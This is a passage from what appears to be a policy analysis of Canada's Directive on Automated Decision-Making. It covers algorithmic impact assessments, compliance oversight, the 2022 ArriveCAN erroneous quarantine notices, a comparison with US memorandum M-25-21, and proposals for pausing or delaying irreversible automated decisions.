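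These omissions matter because they concern the facts a refused applicant would most want to know. But they only show what the register leaves out. A department could train its officers well and not report it there, because the register has no field for training. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe front-line work or undocumented systems. The coding also required interpretation. One author did the first round, the team settled disagreements by discussion, and they didn't calculate how often coders agreed. The simple counts are therefore more reliable than the broader claim that the register makes AI look like dependable equipment instead of something people can contest.

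Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Each entry could state whether the system supports an administrative decision, give its impact level and link to its AIA, or explain why none is required. Outsiders could then compare the two lists properly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* records a public consultation on the register from January to March 2026. The Secretariat aimed to publish a second version by the end of the year and reported "substantial progress" in June.

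### What published forms can't reveal

Departments publish the final AIA for a system they intend to use, so the public record leaves out projects they dropped before that point. Suppose a department designed software to cut off benefits automatically, scored it at Level IV and dropped it because it would have needed Treasury Board approval. The Directive would have prevented a dangerous system, but the public record wouldn't show it. If the department instead added an officer to the process and scored the new version at Level II, the published AIA wouldn't mention the earlier plan.

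This makes the apparent absence of Level IV systems hard to interpret. Departments may be avoiding the most dangerous kinds of automation, either because of the Directive or because they never wanted them. They may also be scoring risky systems too low, or the scoring method may make Level IV nearly impossible to reach. The published record would look much the same in each case.

The Secretariat may not know either whether departments consider Level III and IV projects and drop them before launch, because the older online questionnaire kept a department's answers on the user's own computer. It could ask departments to report how many design-stage assessments they complete each year, at what levels, and what became of the projects. Totals without names would be enough to answer the question. Some teams might then avoid assessing early ideas, so the reports would work best if teams weren't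 penalized for high scores.

The forms also don't show how a system performed in use. For example, they record that a department has a way to log overrides, but not how many overrides there were. The Open Government Portal record for the employment insurance model is a partial exception, since the department added an update in which it called the July 2023 launch successful. The model was meant to clear a backlog, and the department measured success by the work completed. Counting the underpaid claimants whom the spot checks found would be a better test of whether "reversible" was the right answer.

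## Who checks compliance, and what have the checks found?

Departments mostly check their own compliance with the Directive. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees them and several independent bodies can investigate, but very little of what they have published is about the Directive. The clearest finding came in December 2023, when the Auditor General's office told members of Parliament that the immigration department had complied with the requirements for one automated tool.

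The table lists the main checks. None of the independent bodies can order a department to switch a system off.

| Who checks | What they can inspect | Can they stop a system? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant deputy minister | Everything about the program's own system | Yes | The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), the peer review or a summary, and results on effectiveness |
| Departmental internal audit | Any program in the department | No | Audit reports, with management's response |
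| Treasury Board Secretariat | AIAs and the evidence behind them | Not directly, though the Treasury Board can restrict a department's authority | Guidance, and possibly an annual summary |
| Auditor General | Nearly any federal program, including tax | No | Reports to Parliament |
| Privacy Commissioner | How institutions handle personal information | No | Annual reports and many investigation findings |
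| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Security and intelligence work in any department, including classified records | No | Public versions of its reports, without the secret parts |

### Checks inside departments

The assistant deputy minister who runs the program is the first to check compliance. According to Mabkhout, clause 6.3.2 of the 2025 text requires regular monitoring of a system's outcomes and regular checks that it complies with human rights obligations, the relevant statutes and the Directive. Mabkhout also says that tests before launch must now look for possible human rights violations.

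This official knows the system best and can stop it immediately, but also approved the AIA and the launch, so finding a breach usually means admitting a mistake.

Internal auditors are more independent because they work for the department but don't run the program. Under the Policy on Internal Audit, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires every department with annual funding above $300 million to have an internal audit function. Management must respond formally to the auditors' recommendations. The department must also promptly tell the Comptroller General, who oversees internal audit across government, about any problem that may need the Secretariat's involvement. An auditor who found that a team never ran the bias tests it reported in its AIA could therefore bring this to the Secretariat's attention.

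However, the auditors may never examine a given system, because departments choose most audits by risk, and a licensing tool that a team has scored at Level I will seldom seem urgent. When they do examine one, the results can be useful to outsiders. The Government of Canada's *Key compliance attributes of internal audit* shows that the immigration department publishes its audit reports and tells its audit committee twice a year how far managers have acted on the recommendations. An audit of a whole program might cover an automated system in only a few paragraphs, so evidence about the Directive could be scattered through reports on other subjects.

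The Institute of Internal Auditors has asked the federal minister for AI to create a separate directive on internal audit of AI, with a consistent framework for giving departments independent assurance that their controls work. The institute has an interest in the outcome because it represents the people who would do this work, but the gap in auditing is real. The January 2026 guide on AI responsibilities from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends "robust tracking, assessment and monitoring", mainly to help promising uses of AI advance. It gives departments' chief data officers a leading role and includes no call for audits of compliance with the Directive.

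Auditing only the systems with published assessments would cost much less than auditing all AI. Departments had published assessments for about 27 systems by the spring of 2026, so auditing each one every three years would take about nine audits a year across the government.

### What the Secretariat receives

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer is responsible for overseeing compliance and also helps departments complete their AIAs. Combining these jobs may make teams less willing to ask for help, because the same office is looking for breaches.

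The Chief Information Officer's oversight role seems to have grown. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat made the officer responsible for guidance, the AIA and working with other governments and sectors, but not for monitoring compliance. The November 2024 draft added a duty to monitor how departments implement the Directive and recommend actions to them, but it still didn't let the officer order departments to act.

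The draft also provided for two new reports. One was a compliance summary that an assistant deputy minister would send to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat before launch. This requirement probably survived in some form as clause 6.5.2. In its consultation deck, the Secretariat proposed publishing an annual summary of these reports on the Open Government Portal.

It is much less certain that the Treasury Board adopted the annual summary. The draft put it in clause 8.5, among the Secretariat's own duties. But the clauses Mabkhout cites show that section 8 of the adopted text covers which institutions the Directive applies to, a subject previously covered in section 9. The Treasury Board may have moved the summary to another section or dropped it. The Secretariat apparently hasn't published one yet.

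If the adopted clause follows the draft, a department that has met only nine of ten requirements would have no obvious place to say so in the summary before launch, which the deck describes as a report "confirming compliance". The Secretariat would learn more from a form that listed each requirement, with a box for "not yet met" and a date. The summary would also be due before a system enters production, and systems already running in June 2025 have passed that point. Unless the final text deals with those systems separately, the Secretariat might receive summaries only for new ones.

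The Secretariat also scores departments through its Management Accountability Framework, a regular assessment of how well they are managed. In its 2023 reply to Parliament, IRCC reported a perfect score on the questions about the Directive and said nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach.

That is only partly reassuring, because when the department gave this answer, its visitor visa system still relied on the incomplete 2018 peer review. This may not have been a breach, since the deadline for existing systems hadn't passed. But it suggests a department could get full marks while an important safeguard was incomplete. The questions may have tested whether the department had published its assessments and set up procedures, which is easier to verify than whether the procedures work.

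### Access to vendors' software

The Directive requires departments that use software under a proprietary licence to keep a right of access to it, so that auditors can examine the software rather than rely on the company's description of it.

Under the 2023 text, the government retained the right to access and test the system, including every released version of its components, when necessary for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, enforcement action or court case. It could also authorize outsiders to do the testing. Clauses 6.2.6.1 and 6.2.6.2 of the 2025 text keep both rights. By Mabkhout's account, the first right is now somewhat broader, because it covers testing and monitoring whenever they are needed, with audits and court cases only as examples. If so, a department should be able to test a vendor's model every few months without first opening an investigation.

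The right to access old versions matters because an updated version might score the same claim very differently. Suppose a vendor's software scored a claim in March, the vendor updated it in June, and an auditor arrived in September. To find out whether the software treated the claimant fairly, the auditor would need the March version, the claimant's data as it stood in March and the settings the department was using then.

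The Directive doesn't bind the vendor, so all of this has to be in the contract. Bitar and colleagues describe the federal list of AI suppliers as naming more than 100 companies that would be capable of meeting the Directive's requirements, but a capable company can still sign a contract with a weak access clause. Access is probably hardest to get for a general AI model that the vendor runs on its own computers. The vendor may let the department send it test cases but refuse to hand over the model, and may retire old versions on its own schedule. The department could keep its own record of inputs and outputs, which would show what the model did but not always why.

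### The Auditor General's finding

The Auditor General can audit almost any federal program, see its records and report to Parliament. In 2023 the office reported on how the immigration department processes permanent residence applications, and the public accounts committee then held a hearing. The Canadian Bar Association cites the report in a submission.

According to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2023), the auditors found that the department "did comply with the requirements", particularly in its quality management of the automated tool. They were concerned about who benefited from the tool, which handled one decision point and led to faster processing for applicants who met its criteria. The department had intended officers to use the time saved on other applicants' files, but this had not yet happened.

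A department can evidently follow the Directive even if only some applicants benefit. If software approves eligibility for the simple files and the department assigns the freed officers to other work, people with complicated files gain nothing. The department could then publish a large drop in average processing time without mentioning that only the simple files moved faster.

In its briefing for the hearing, IRCC said that it "strives to ensure compliance" with the Directive. It cited an extensive review for bias, officers' power to overturn automated decisions, and human testing and approval of any system change. The briefing would have been more persuasive if it had included the results of these safeguards, such as how many automated decisions officers had overturned.

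The audit is good evidence about that tool at that time, but weak evidence about the rest of the government. If one system in five breached the Directive, an auditor who picked a single system at random would find nothing wrong four times out of five. The audited tool wasn't picked at random either. It belongs to the immigration department, which has published more assessments than any other and has probably had the most practice. The audit also predates the 2025 amendments, so it can't show whether departments meet the newer requirements.

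### Privacy and national security reviews

The Privacy Commissioner enforces the Privacy Act, not the Directive. The two partly overlap, because the Act requires institutions to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use in decisions about people is accurate, current and complete. The Commissioner can start an investigation without a complaint and can compel evidence. The Commissioner has applied the Act to automated error in the ArriveCAN border app.

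A department could skip its peer review or fail to explain a refusal without violating the Privacy Act. However, the Act covers the Canada Revenue Agency and many other bodies that the Directive doesn't, so the Privacy Commissioner can investigate them. After an investigation, the Commissioner makes recommendations, which the institution may reject.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency partly makes up for the Directive's exclusion of national security systems. It can see almost any record except cabinet secrets, and it considers whether an agency's actions were lawful, reasonable and necessary. Excluded systems can't breach the Directive, but the reviewers could still check whether the agency using the system had tested it for bias and followed the Secretariat's advice to meet the requirements voluntarily. If the system was secret, the public might learn little about what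 the reviewers found.

### What the government's own reviews measured

The Secretariat's periodic reviews have mostly examined the Directive's wording rather than departments' compliance with it. In 2021 the law professor Teresa Scassa criticized the draft review that Reevely obtained for this, pointing out that it had no data on how often departments used the Directive, for which programs, or how well it worked. Only two systems had been through the assessment by then.

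In the third review, Bitar and colleagues counted five published assessments and offered several reasons for the low number. The Directive covered only systems developed or bought after April 2020, departments had moved staff to the pandemic response, and many institutions might not have known about the Directive or understood what it covered. The last reason is the most worrying, because a team that has never heard of the Directive won't ask whether it applies. Bitar and colleagues didn't estimate how many systems should have had an assessment, so their count can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

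By the fourth review, the Secretariat had an explicit goal, stated in its deck, to "increase and verify" compliance. This suggests that officials weren't satisfied with either the level of compliance or their knowledge of it. The deck gives no figures for how many departments were complying or which requirements they missed most often.

Part of the reason may be that the Secretariat originally had to review the Directive every six months. Mabkhout notes that this kept the responsible team constantly revising it, with too little time to consult people properly. The move to a two-year cycle should leave more time for checking compliance, but it doesn't require any checks.

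The portal had 32 assessment reports in early 2026, far fewer than the number of systems in the AI Register. Mabkhout argues that the Directive's status as soft law has probably contributed to the slow pace. That is plausible, but many of the systems in the register may be exempt, and finding out would require checking each one.

### Missing, late and inaccurate assessments

The absence of a published AIA has several possible explanations, and an auditor would need different evidence for each, though critics often treat it as a breach.

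| Situation | Is it a breach? | What an auditor would need | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Yes, if the system is in production and within scope | The system's launch date and its part in decisions | Immigration sorting tools, if their rules assess risk |
| Late | Usually, under the rules in force since 2023 | The dates of launch and publication | The veterans' mental health system |
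| Inaccurate or out of date | Yes, if the answers don't describe the system in use | Test results, contracts and the system itself | The employment insurance model's answers about its connections |
| Outside scope | No | Evidence for the test the system fails | Electronic travel authorizations, because of the system's age |

The immigration department's 2025 Question Period Note shows how hard it is to tell the first and last situations apart. In it, the department says it conducts AIAs for all automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not they use AI. That claim is too broad, because the department did none for electronic travel authorizations. It may also be wrong about the four sorting tools without an assessment, depending on their rules. An auditor could settle this quickly by reading the rules, but outsiders can't see them.

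Whether a late assessment breaks the rules also depends on its date. Bitar and colleagues found that the directive's earlier text was unclear about when departments had to publish, so Veterans Affairs may not have broken any rule with its late assessment in 2022. The 2023 amendments required publication before launch, but the Government of Canada gave new systems until that October to adjust. An assessment published a few weeks after an August 2023 launch would therefore be late, but perhaps not a breach.

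Inaccurate assessments are probably the hardest to catch, because the department appears to have complied. An outsider can sometimes find a contradiction between two answers, as in the employment insurance form. But if a department wrongly answers that its decisions are easy to reverse, and its other answers are consistent with that, an outsider can't spot the error from the form. An auditor would have to find people who had received wrong decisions from the system and check whether they got their money or status back.

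An assessment can also become inaccurate without anyone making a mistake. If a department adds a new group of clients to a system and leaves the old AIA online, the form no longer matches the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires a new assessment after a significant modification, so an auditor should compare the form with both the original design and the record of changes.

A useful audit would have to start from a list of programs and check what software each one uses. Auditors who chose only from the published assessments would miss every system that should have an assessment but doesn't. A small sample of the published assessments could also mislead. If five of the 27 assessed systems had serious faults, a random sample of ten would miss all five about 8% of the time.

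### Penalties

The Treasury Board's general framework for managing compliance sets out consequences for institutions and individuals. Bitar and colleagues explain that the mildest are training, education and collaboration. In severe cases, an individual could face a financial penalty, and the Treasury Board could limit an institution's authority.

As of a 2022 report, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the Directive, and no later penalty appears to be public. The mildest consequences, such as a meeting or a training session, are hard to distinguish from ordinary help, so the Secretariat may have dealt with some breaches this way without any announcement.

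The 2025 amendments may have removed the Directive's own section on consequences. The draft was meant to cut wording that repeated the parent Policy on Service and Digital, and the adopted text has one fewer section before the section on application. The parent policy still provides for the penalties, but if the section is gone, an official reading only the Directive would be less likely to notice them.

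Mabkhout doubts that the threat is a strong one, because in practice only the assistant deputy minister is likely to be held responsible, and only if someone decides to impose a sanction. Departments also need the Treasury Board's approval to fund their operations, and Mabkhout identifies the possible loss of money as a stronger incentive to comply. But if the Treasury Board cut a benefits program's budget because its AIA was wrong, claimants would wait longer for their payments, and some of them might be the same people the software had treated unfairly.

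Limiting the department's authority to use the system would be a better penalty for a serious breach, since it would restrict the automation itself. For smaller breaches, publishing the department's name and the missing requirement might be enough. Harsh penalties for individuals could backfire while the Secretariat depends on departments to report their own failures, because an assistant deputy minister who expects a fine has a good reason not to report one. The Secretariat could be more lenient about problems that departments report themselves than about those auditors discover, but that would work only if departments thought an auditor might come.

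## Do the requirements slow or stop automated action that cannot be undone?

The Directive can delay a system's launch, and at Levels III and IV a deputy head or the Treasury Board can block it. After launch, the Directive slows individual decisions only at Levels III and IV, where a human must make the final decision. None of its requirements makes a harmful decision reversible.

| Effect | What could produce it | Levels | Public evidence |
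|---|---|---|---|
| A later launch | Assessments, tests, peer review | All, but mainly II and above | Suggested review time of one to three months, but no dated case of a delay |
| No launch | Refusal of approval | Mainly III and IV | No known refusal |
| Slower decisions after launch | A human final decision | III and IV | No system confirmed at these levels |
| Reversal of a decision | Appeals and reconsiderations that already exist | All, if the program has them | Varies by program |

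### Delays before launch

Peer review probably adds the most time. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for it. The review should come after the privacy assessments, and once the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and security assessments are at least under way, so a team can't do all the steps at the same time. Level I systems need no review and can launch sooner.

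No department appears to have published dates for a launch that the Directive delayed. The Open Government Portal shows when a department released its final AIA, but not when it completed the first one at the design stage, so outsiders can't measure the time between the first AIA and the launch. Departments could fix this by publishing the dates of each system's first AIA, the start and end of its peer review, and its launch.

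The public dates suggest that some projects were not delayed by the assessment requirement. The visitor visa assessment was published three days before the system's expansion, and the veterans' assessment was published months after the launch. But both cases predate the 2023 rule that departments must publish first, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

The quality of a review also matters much more than its length, because a delay doesn't prevent harm unless somebody uses the time to find a problem. Suppose a benefit system will wrongly stop 40 payments a week. If a three-month review misses the fault, the wrongful stops start three months later at the same rate. If the reviewer finds the fault and the department fixes it, nobody loses a payment because of it.

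### Blocked launches

There is no publicly known case of a deputy head or the Treasury Board refusing to approve a system. The Treasury Board may never have had to rule on one, since no published assessment is known to have reached Level IV.

The Directive could still have stopped projects that never became public, or led departments to choose safer designs. It should encourage designs like the immigration department's approval-only tools, but the visitor visa model predates the Directive, so the department may well have chosen this approach for other reasons.

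The 2023 amendments gave departments a year to bring existing systems into compliance and let them keep using those systems in the meantime. This avoided sudden interruptions to services, but a system without adequate bias testing could keep affecting people for another year.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text does not require a department to switch off a system that breaches the Directive. The Treasury Board can limit a department's authority as a penalty, but somebody would first have to find the breach and persuade ministers to act.

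### Decisions after launch

At Levels I and II, a system can make decisions as fast as its computers and the program's legal authority allow. The 2023 text sets no maximum number of decisions per day and no waiting period before a refusal takes effect. A Level II system could therefore decide in a minute a set of files that would normally take an officer a week.

Suppose a faulty update leads such a system to stop 6,000 people's benefits. At Level II, all 6,000 could lose their payments overnight. At Level III, 30 officers who each approve 50 files a day would need four days. If someone notices the fault at the end of the second day, 3,000 people keep their benefits. The delay can help even if the officers miss the fault, because the first complaints may arrive while thousands of files are still waiting.

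Having an officer sign their letters does not help the other 3,000 people. If someone loses an apartment after missing a rent payment, repaying the benefit won't bring the apartment back. Human approval can reduce the number of people harmed before anyone finds an error, but it doesn't make any decision easier to reverse.

The delay can also disappear if the department raises its targets. If each officer had to approve 200 files a day, the same 30 officers would finish all 6,000 in one day.

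Requiring human decisions slows approvals, which can also cause permanent losses. A veteran who waits an extra month for an officer to approve urgent treatment may be worse off than one whom the software approved by mistake. A rule for irreversible harm therefore has to address harm caused by delay.

Once a decision has taken effect, the Directive relies on the program's existing appeals to reverse it. A court can sometimes stay the decision in the meantime.

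### The ArriveCAN error

The government used the ArriveCAN app to collect travel and health information from people entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022), the government launched the app as voluntary in April 2020, made it mandatory for air travellers seven months later, and extended it to land borders in March 2021.

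In the summer of 2022, travellers had to quarantine for 14 days unless they were fully vaccinated, and the ArriveCAN app determined who was exempt. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains how these determinations went wrong after the Canada Border Services Agency released version 3.0 of the app on 28 June.

The error affected people with Apple devices who selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it. For them, the app never calculated the exemption, so each traveller kept the default value of not exempt.

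Border officers couldn't see the mistake because they used a separate program that ignored the app's value and determined the exemption independently. An officer looking at one of these travellers saw a fully vaccinated person and let them through. The app's record changed only if the officer changed something in the separate program, which the officer had no reason to do.

After the traveller entered Canada, the app sent them notices to quarantine and report on their health or risk a fine of up to $5,000. The wrong value also went to the Public Health Agency of Canada, whose staff could then phone people who hadn't responded to the notices. The callers would have believed that the person had to quarantine.

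| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | The border agency releases version 3.0 | 0 |
| 14 July | The border agency identifies the error | 16 |
| 20 July | The border agency fixes the app | 22 |
| 25 July | The public health agency receives a list of affected travellers | 27 |
| 26 July | The public health agency emails them a correction | 28 |
| 4 August | It emails them again | 37 |

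About 10,200 people received the wrong notices. Someone who arrived on 28 June and obeyed would have finished the quarantine on 12 July, two days before the agency identified the error. If the affected travellers arrived at an even rate, about 6,500 could have completed a full quarantine before the correction on 26 July. Nobody knows how many obeyed, as Global News reported at the time. The government could withdraw the instruction, but it couldn't give back the time people had already spent in quarantine or undo any shifts or funerals they had missed.

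Calling for help didn't always solve the problem. Travellers told Global News that they had reached automated messages or agents who couldn't discuss their case. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, support agents told callers to ignore the notices, update the app and explain the situation when a public health officer phoned. That advice was correct, but travellers had to trust it over a written notice threatening a fine.

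### What the Privacy Commissioner found

In May 2023 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act by not taking all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used was accurate. The Commissioner's office identified failures in testing, human intervention and correction.

The agency had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken existing features. It argued that nobody can find every error before a release. The Commissioner agreed, but said the agency hadn't shown that returning to a saved form was unusual. The agency also knew about the risk of wrongful quarantine notices. Since at least April 2022, its support form had included an option for vaccinated travellers who were receiving them.

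The agency also cited pandemic pressure. The emergency orders kept changing, so it had produced 177 releases after the first one, across three platforms in two and a half years. The Commissioner accepted that early releases deserved some latitude but expected better testing after two years, particularly since no urgent rule change seemed to have caused this error.

The finding on human intervention is the most useful for the Directive. The Commissioner expects an identifiable person to take a clear action, such as selecting an option or signing a form, before a harmful decision takes effect. The department should also record the information that person relied on. Officers took part in the ArriveCAN process, but the notices went out by default, whatever the officer had concluded.

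The Commissioner recommended that the agency correct the false quarantine records it still held. In February 2023 the agency refused, arguing that the border measures had ended, that it no longer used the records, and that it would delete them after two years anyway. On 30 May, the day the Commissioner tabled a special report in Parliament, the agency said it had corrected them. The Commissioner could not order the correction, so public embarrassment probably helped.

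### The published assessment for ArriveCAN

The Public Health Agency completed an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for ArriveCAN in October 2021, about 18 months after the app's launch. The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effects as reversible and brief because a border officer would inspect a proof of vaccination by hand if the app couldn't recognize it.

That answer was reasonable for a scanning problem at the border. According to the Government of Canada's record, the assessment covered the automated scanning of vaccination proofs. The 2022 error happened in another part of the app, and its effects began after the officer had finished. The assessment therefore relied on a safeguard that didn't apply to the notices.

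Law professor Teresa Scassa told Global News that two parts of the published form couldn't both be true. According to one, the system made decisions without direct human involvement, while according to the other, it only assisted human decision-makers.

The assessment was also out of date. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the government hadn't repeated the assessment when it significantly updated the app, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The witness linked the error to the June update, which added an advance customs declaration to the Apple version.

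The next table considers how well the Directive's main safeguards might have caught the error.

| Safeguard | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Probably, if a tester had saved a form, reopened it and followed the case through to the notices |
| A new AIA after a major update | Perhaps, if the team had described how the notices went out, but a questionnaire can't find a software bug |
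| Peer review | Perhaps, if the reviewer had traced a notice back to the officer's decision |
| A human final decision | Probably not by itself, since the agency already believed that officers made the decision |
| Monitoring | Yes, but only after the first wrong notices |

Of the directive's requirements, testing had the best chance of slowing or stopping the automated action in this case. The Treasury Board probably added accuracy testing in 2025, and it fits this case better than the older tests for bias.

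Raising the app to Level III might have changed little, because the agency could have met the requirement for a human decision-maker on paper by pointing to its border officers. A more substantial change would have required the Commissioner's stricter standard, under which the officer's decision itself triggers the notice.

Monitoring totals would probably have failed too, because the error affected only 0.5% of submissions during the period. Comparing the two programs would have worked much better. The system could have held the notice and alerted someone whenever an officer's program showed a traveller as exempt but the app showed the same traveller as not exempt. The first affected traveller would have triggered the alert on the first day.

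The Directive might not even cover the faulty calculation today. Emergency orders set the criteria for quarantine, and the current scope guide leaves out software that only applies clear legal rules. Recognizing a vaccination certificate involves more judgment, but that part didn't fail.

### The American duty to stop non-compliant AI

The United States has a more direct rule on stopping systems. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal.

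Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. Canada's 2023 text has no equivalent duty.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but only after determining in writing that following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must track waivers and report them to the budget office.

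The American approach has some advantages for irreversible decisions. A system counts as high-impact because of how its output is used, so a department can't offset severe effects with low scores for its data or technology. An official who discovers that a system was never properly tested also has a clear instruction to stop using it.

The American waiver is a weakness because the official who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the AI. In Canada, an exception has to go to a government-wide board, although that board specializes in technology projects. Both countries also let the agency that uses the system classify it. The American definition covers only AI, so ordinary software like the faulty part of ArriveCAN could fall outside it.

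A duty to stop would have protected only some of the travellers affected in the ArriveCAN case, because the border agency did not identify the error until 14 July. If the agency had switched off the notices that day instead of leaving them on until it fixed the app six days later, it might have spared roughly 2,800 of the 10,200 travellers, assuming they arrived at an even rate. The American duty would have applied only if the error also meant that the agency had failed to follow a required practice.

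This comparison uses memorandum M-25-21 as OMB issued it. OMB can amend or withdraw the memorandum without a vote in Congress, and the one it replaced was only about a year old. The Directive can also be amended or withdrawn without a vote in Parliament, but its basic structure has lasted since 2019.

### Too weak or too slow?

Supporters of the Directive have a good case that its main benefits come before launch. A team that learns during design that its system would need a deputy head's approval can add an officer, automate only favourable decisions, or drop the project. These changes can prevent harm that no later payment could undo, but the public evidence can't show how often this happens.

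There is better evidence that a public record is useful. ArriveCAN's assessment did not prevent the error, but because the Public Health Agency had published it, Scassa could point out its contradictions within weeks. The Privacy Commissioner could also compare its "reversible" rating with what had happened. Without the assessment, the government could more easily have described the incident as an unforeseeable bug.

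Critics who consider the Directive too weak object mainly that the executive grades and approves its own systems. AIGS Canada's proposal for safety cases and continuous monitoring is partly a response to this. *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services*, published in the Canadian policy magazine *Policy Options* in April 2026, gives a similar warning about the government's plans. It cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as examples of what can happen without human judgment.

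The ArriveCAN case supports much of this criticism. The assessment came late and did not cover the notices, and the border agency resisted correcting its records even after an independent investigation. But some of the failures were ordinary mistakes that an outside approver could also have missed. An independent regulator reading the 2021 assessment would have seen a plausible account of officers checking documents at the border. It could have found the error only with access to the software and a reason to test the save button.

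The opposite complaint is that the Directive is too slow for a government that wants to use much more AI. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy that promises new legislation, investments and programs over five years (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). If departments try many more systems, reviews of one to three months could become a bottleneck.

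Frequent updates make this harder. ArriveCAN's 177 later releases averaged about one every five days, or about one every two weeks on each platform. A full peer review of every release would have been impossible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises teams that develop software in short cycles to complete the review before the first version goes into production. That is practical, but the system people use two years later may be very different from the one that was reviewed.

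Blycha and colleagues argue that courts and other existing legal processes are too slow for AI agents because they deal with responsibility after the agent has acted. They want software to check an agent's legal authority at the time of each action. This would suit irreversible actions in principle, but they acknowledge that their system still needs empirical validation.

There is more evidence that the Directive is too weak than that it is too slow. ArriveCAN harmed identifiable people, while no department has published a dated example of a useful system that the Directive delayed. The complaint about speed still has some merit for large numbers of low-risk systems. The Treasury Board could address both concerns by asking for less paperwork where mistakes are easy to fix and putting the effort saved into controlling harmful decisions after launch.

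### Changes aimed at irreversible decisions

The simplest change would be to put any system with irreversible effects at Level III or above, so that a human had to make each final decision. This would take up officers' time and could delay helpful approvals. If an officer had to approve every application for the veterans' mental health benefit, for example, eligible people could wait longer for care. The questionnaire should therefore have separate questions about wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, and a human decision should be mandatory only for whichever of the two can't be undone.

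Another option is to postpone the effect of a harmful decision. If software recommended stopping a benefit, payments could continue for 30 days while the person responded. This would leave time to correct a mistake before payments stopped, which a faster human decision would not.

The cost depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a department stops 1,000 benefits a month, each worth $1,500 a month. The table shows the cost of continuing everyone's payments for 30 days, before the department recovers any money.

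| Share of stops that are wrong | Eligible people protected | Paid to ineligible people | Cost per eligible person protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | $1,425,000 | $28,500 |
| 30% | 300 | $1,050,000 | $3,500 |

At an error rate of 5%, phoning each person before stopping the payments would probably be a better use of the money than the delay. At 30%, the delay looks much more reasonable, though the department should also ask why it is using a system that makes so many errors. A ten-day delay would cut the cost by about two-thirds but give people less time to find documents.

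Postponement, like a stay, doesn't help new applicants, who would need interim payments or a faster decision. An immigration department could ask applicants whether they were travelling for a fixed event, such as a wedding, and have an officer decide those files before the date. Applicants might lie about this, so the officer would have to ask for proof. Postponement also doesn't suit harmful decisions that have to take effect immediately, such as suspending the licence for a dangerous drug.

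The Treasury Board could also adopt the Privacy Commissioner's standard and require a recorded human action before a seriously harmful decision takes effect, even at Level II. For ArriveCAN, this should have added little work, since border officers were already looking at the affected travellers' files. It would add more for a system that is now fully automated. If such a system issued 500 refusals a day and an officer spent six minutes on each, the department would need about seven more officers working seven-hour days.

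An automatic pause would be cheaper. The software could stop issuing harmful decisions, while still issuing approvals, when the number of harmful decisions jumped, complaints rose sharply, or two government records disagreed. The department would need staff to investigate false alarms, and a limit on the total number of harmful decisions would still miss small errors like ArriveCAN's.

Departments could also have a duty to suspend harmful decisions whenever they found a serious breach or error, with deadlines for telling people and restoring what they had lost. The deadlines would matter because, in the ArriveCAN case, the travellers waited 12 days for an email after the agency had identified the mistake. Officials might have to process cases by hand until the software was fixed, which would be expensive for a large program. They might also be slower to admit a fault if doing so would create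 a backlog.

Departments need a similar control on what AI agents can do. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible public official couldn't authorize an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. Revoking it doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so departments should delay permanent steps where possible. For example, instead of deleting a client's file, an agent could move it to a protected archive for 30 days, and a human would have to approve its final removal. This would take some storage and staff time, and departments would need to make sure that keeping the file longer didn't violate privacy rules.
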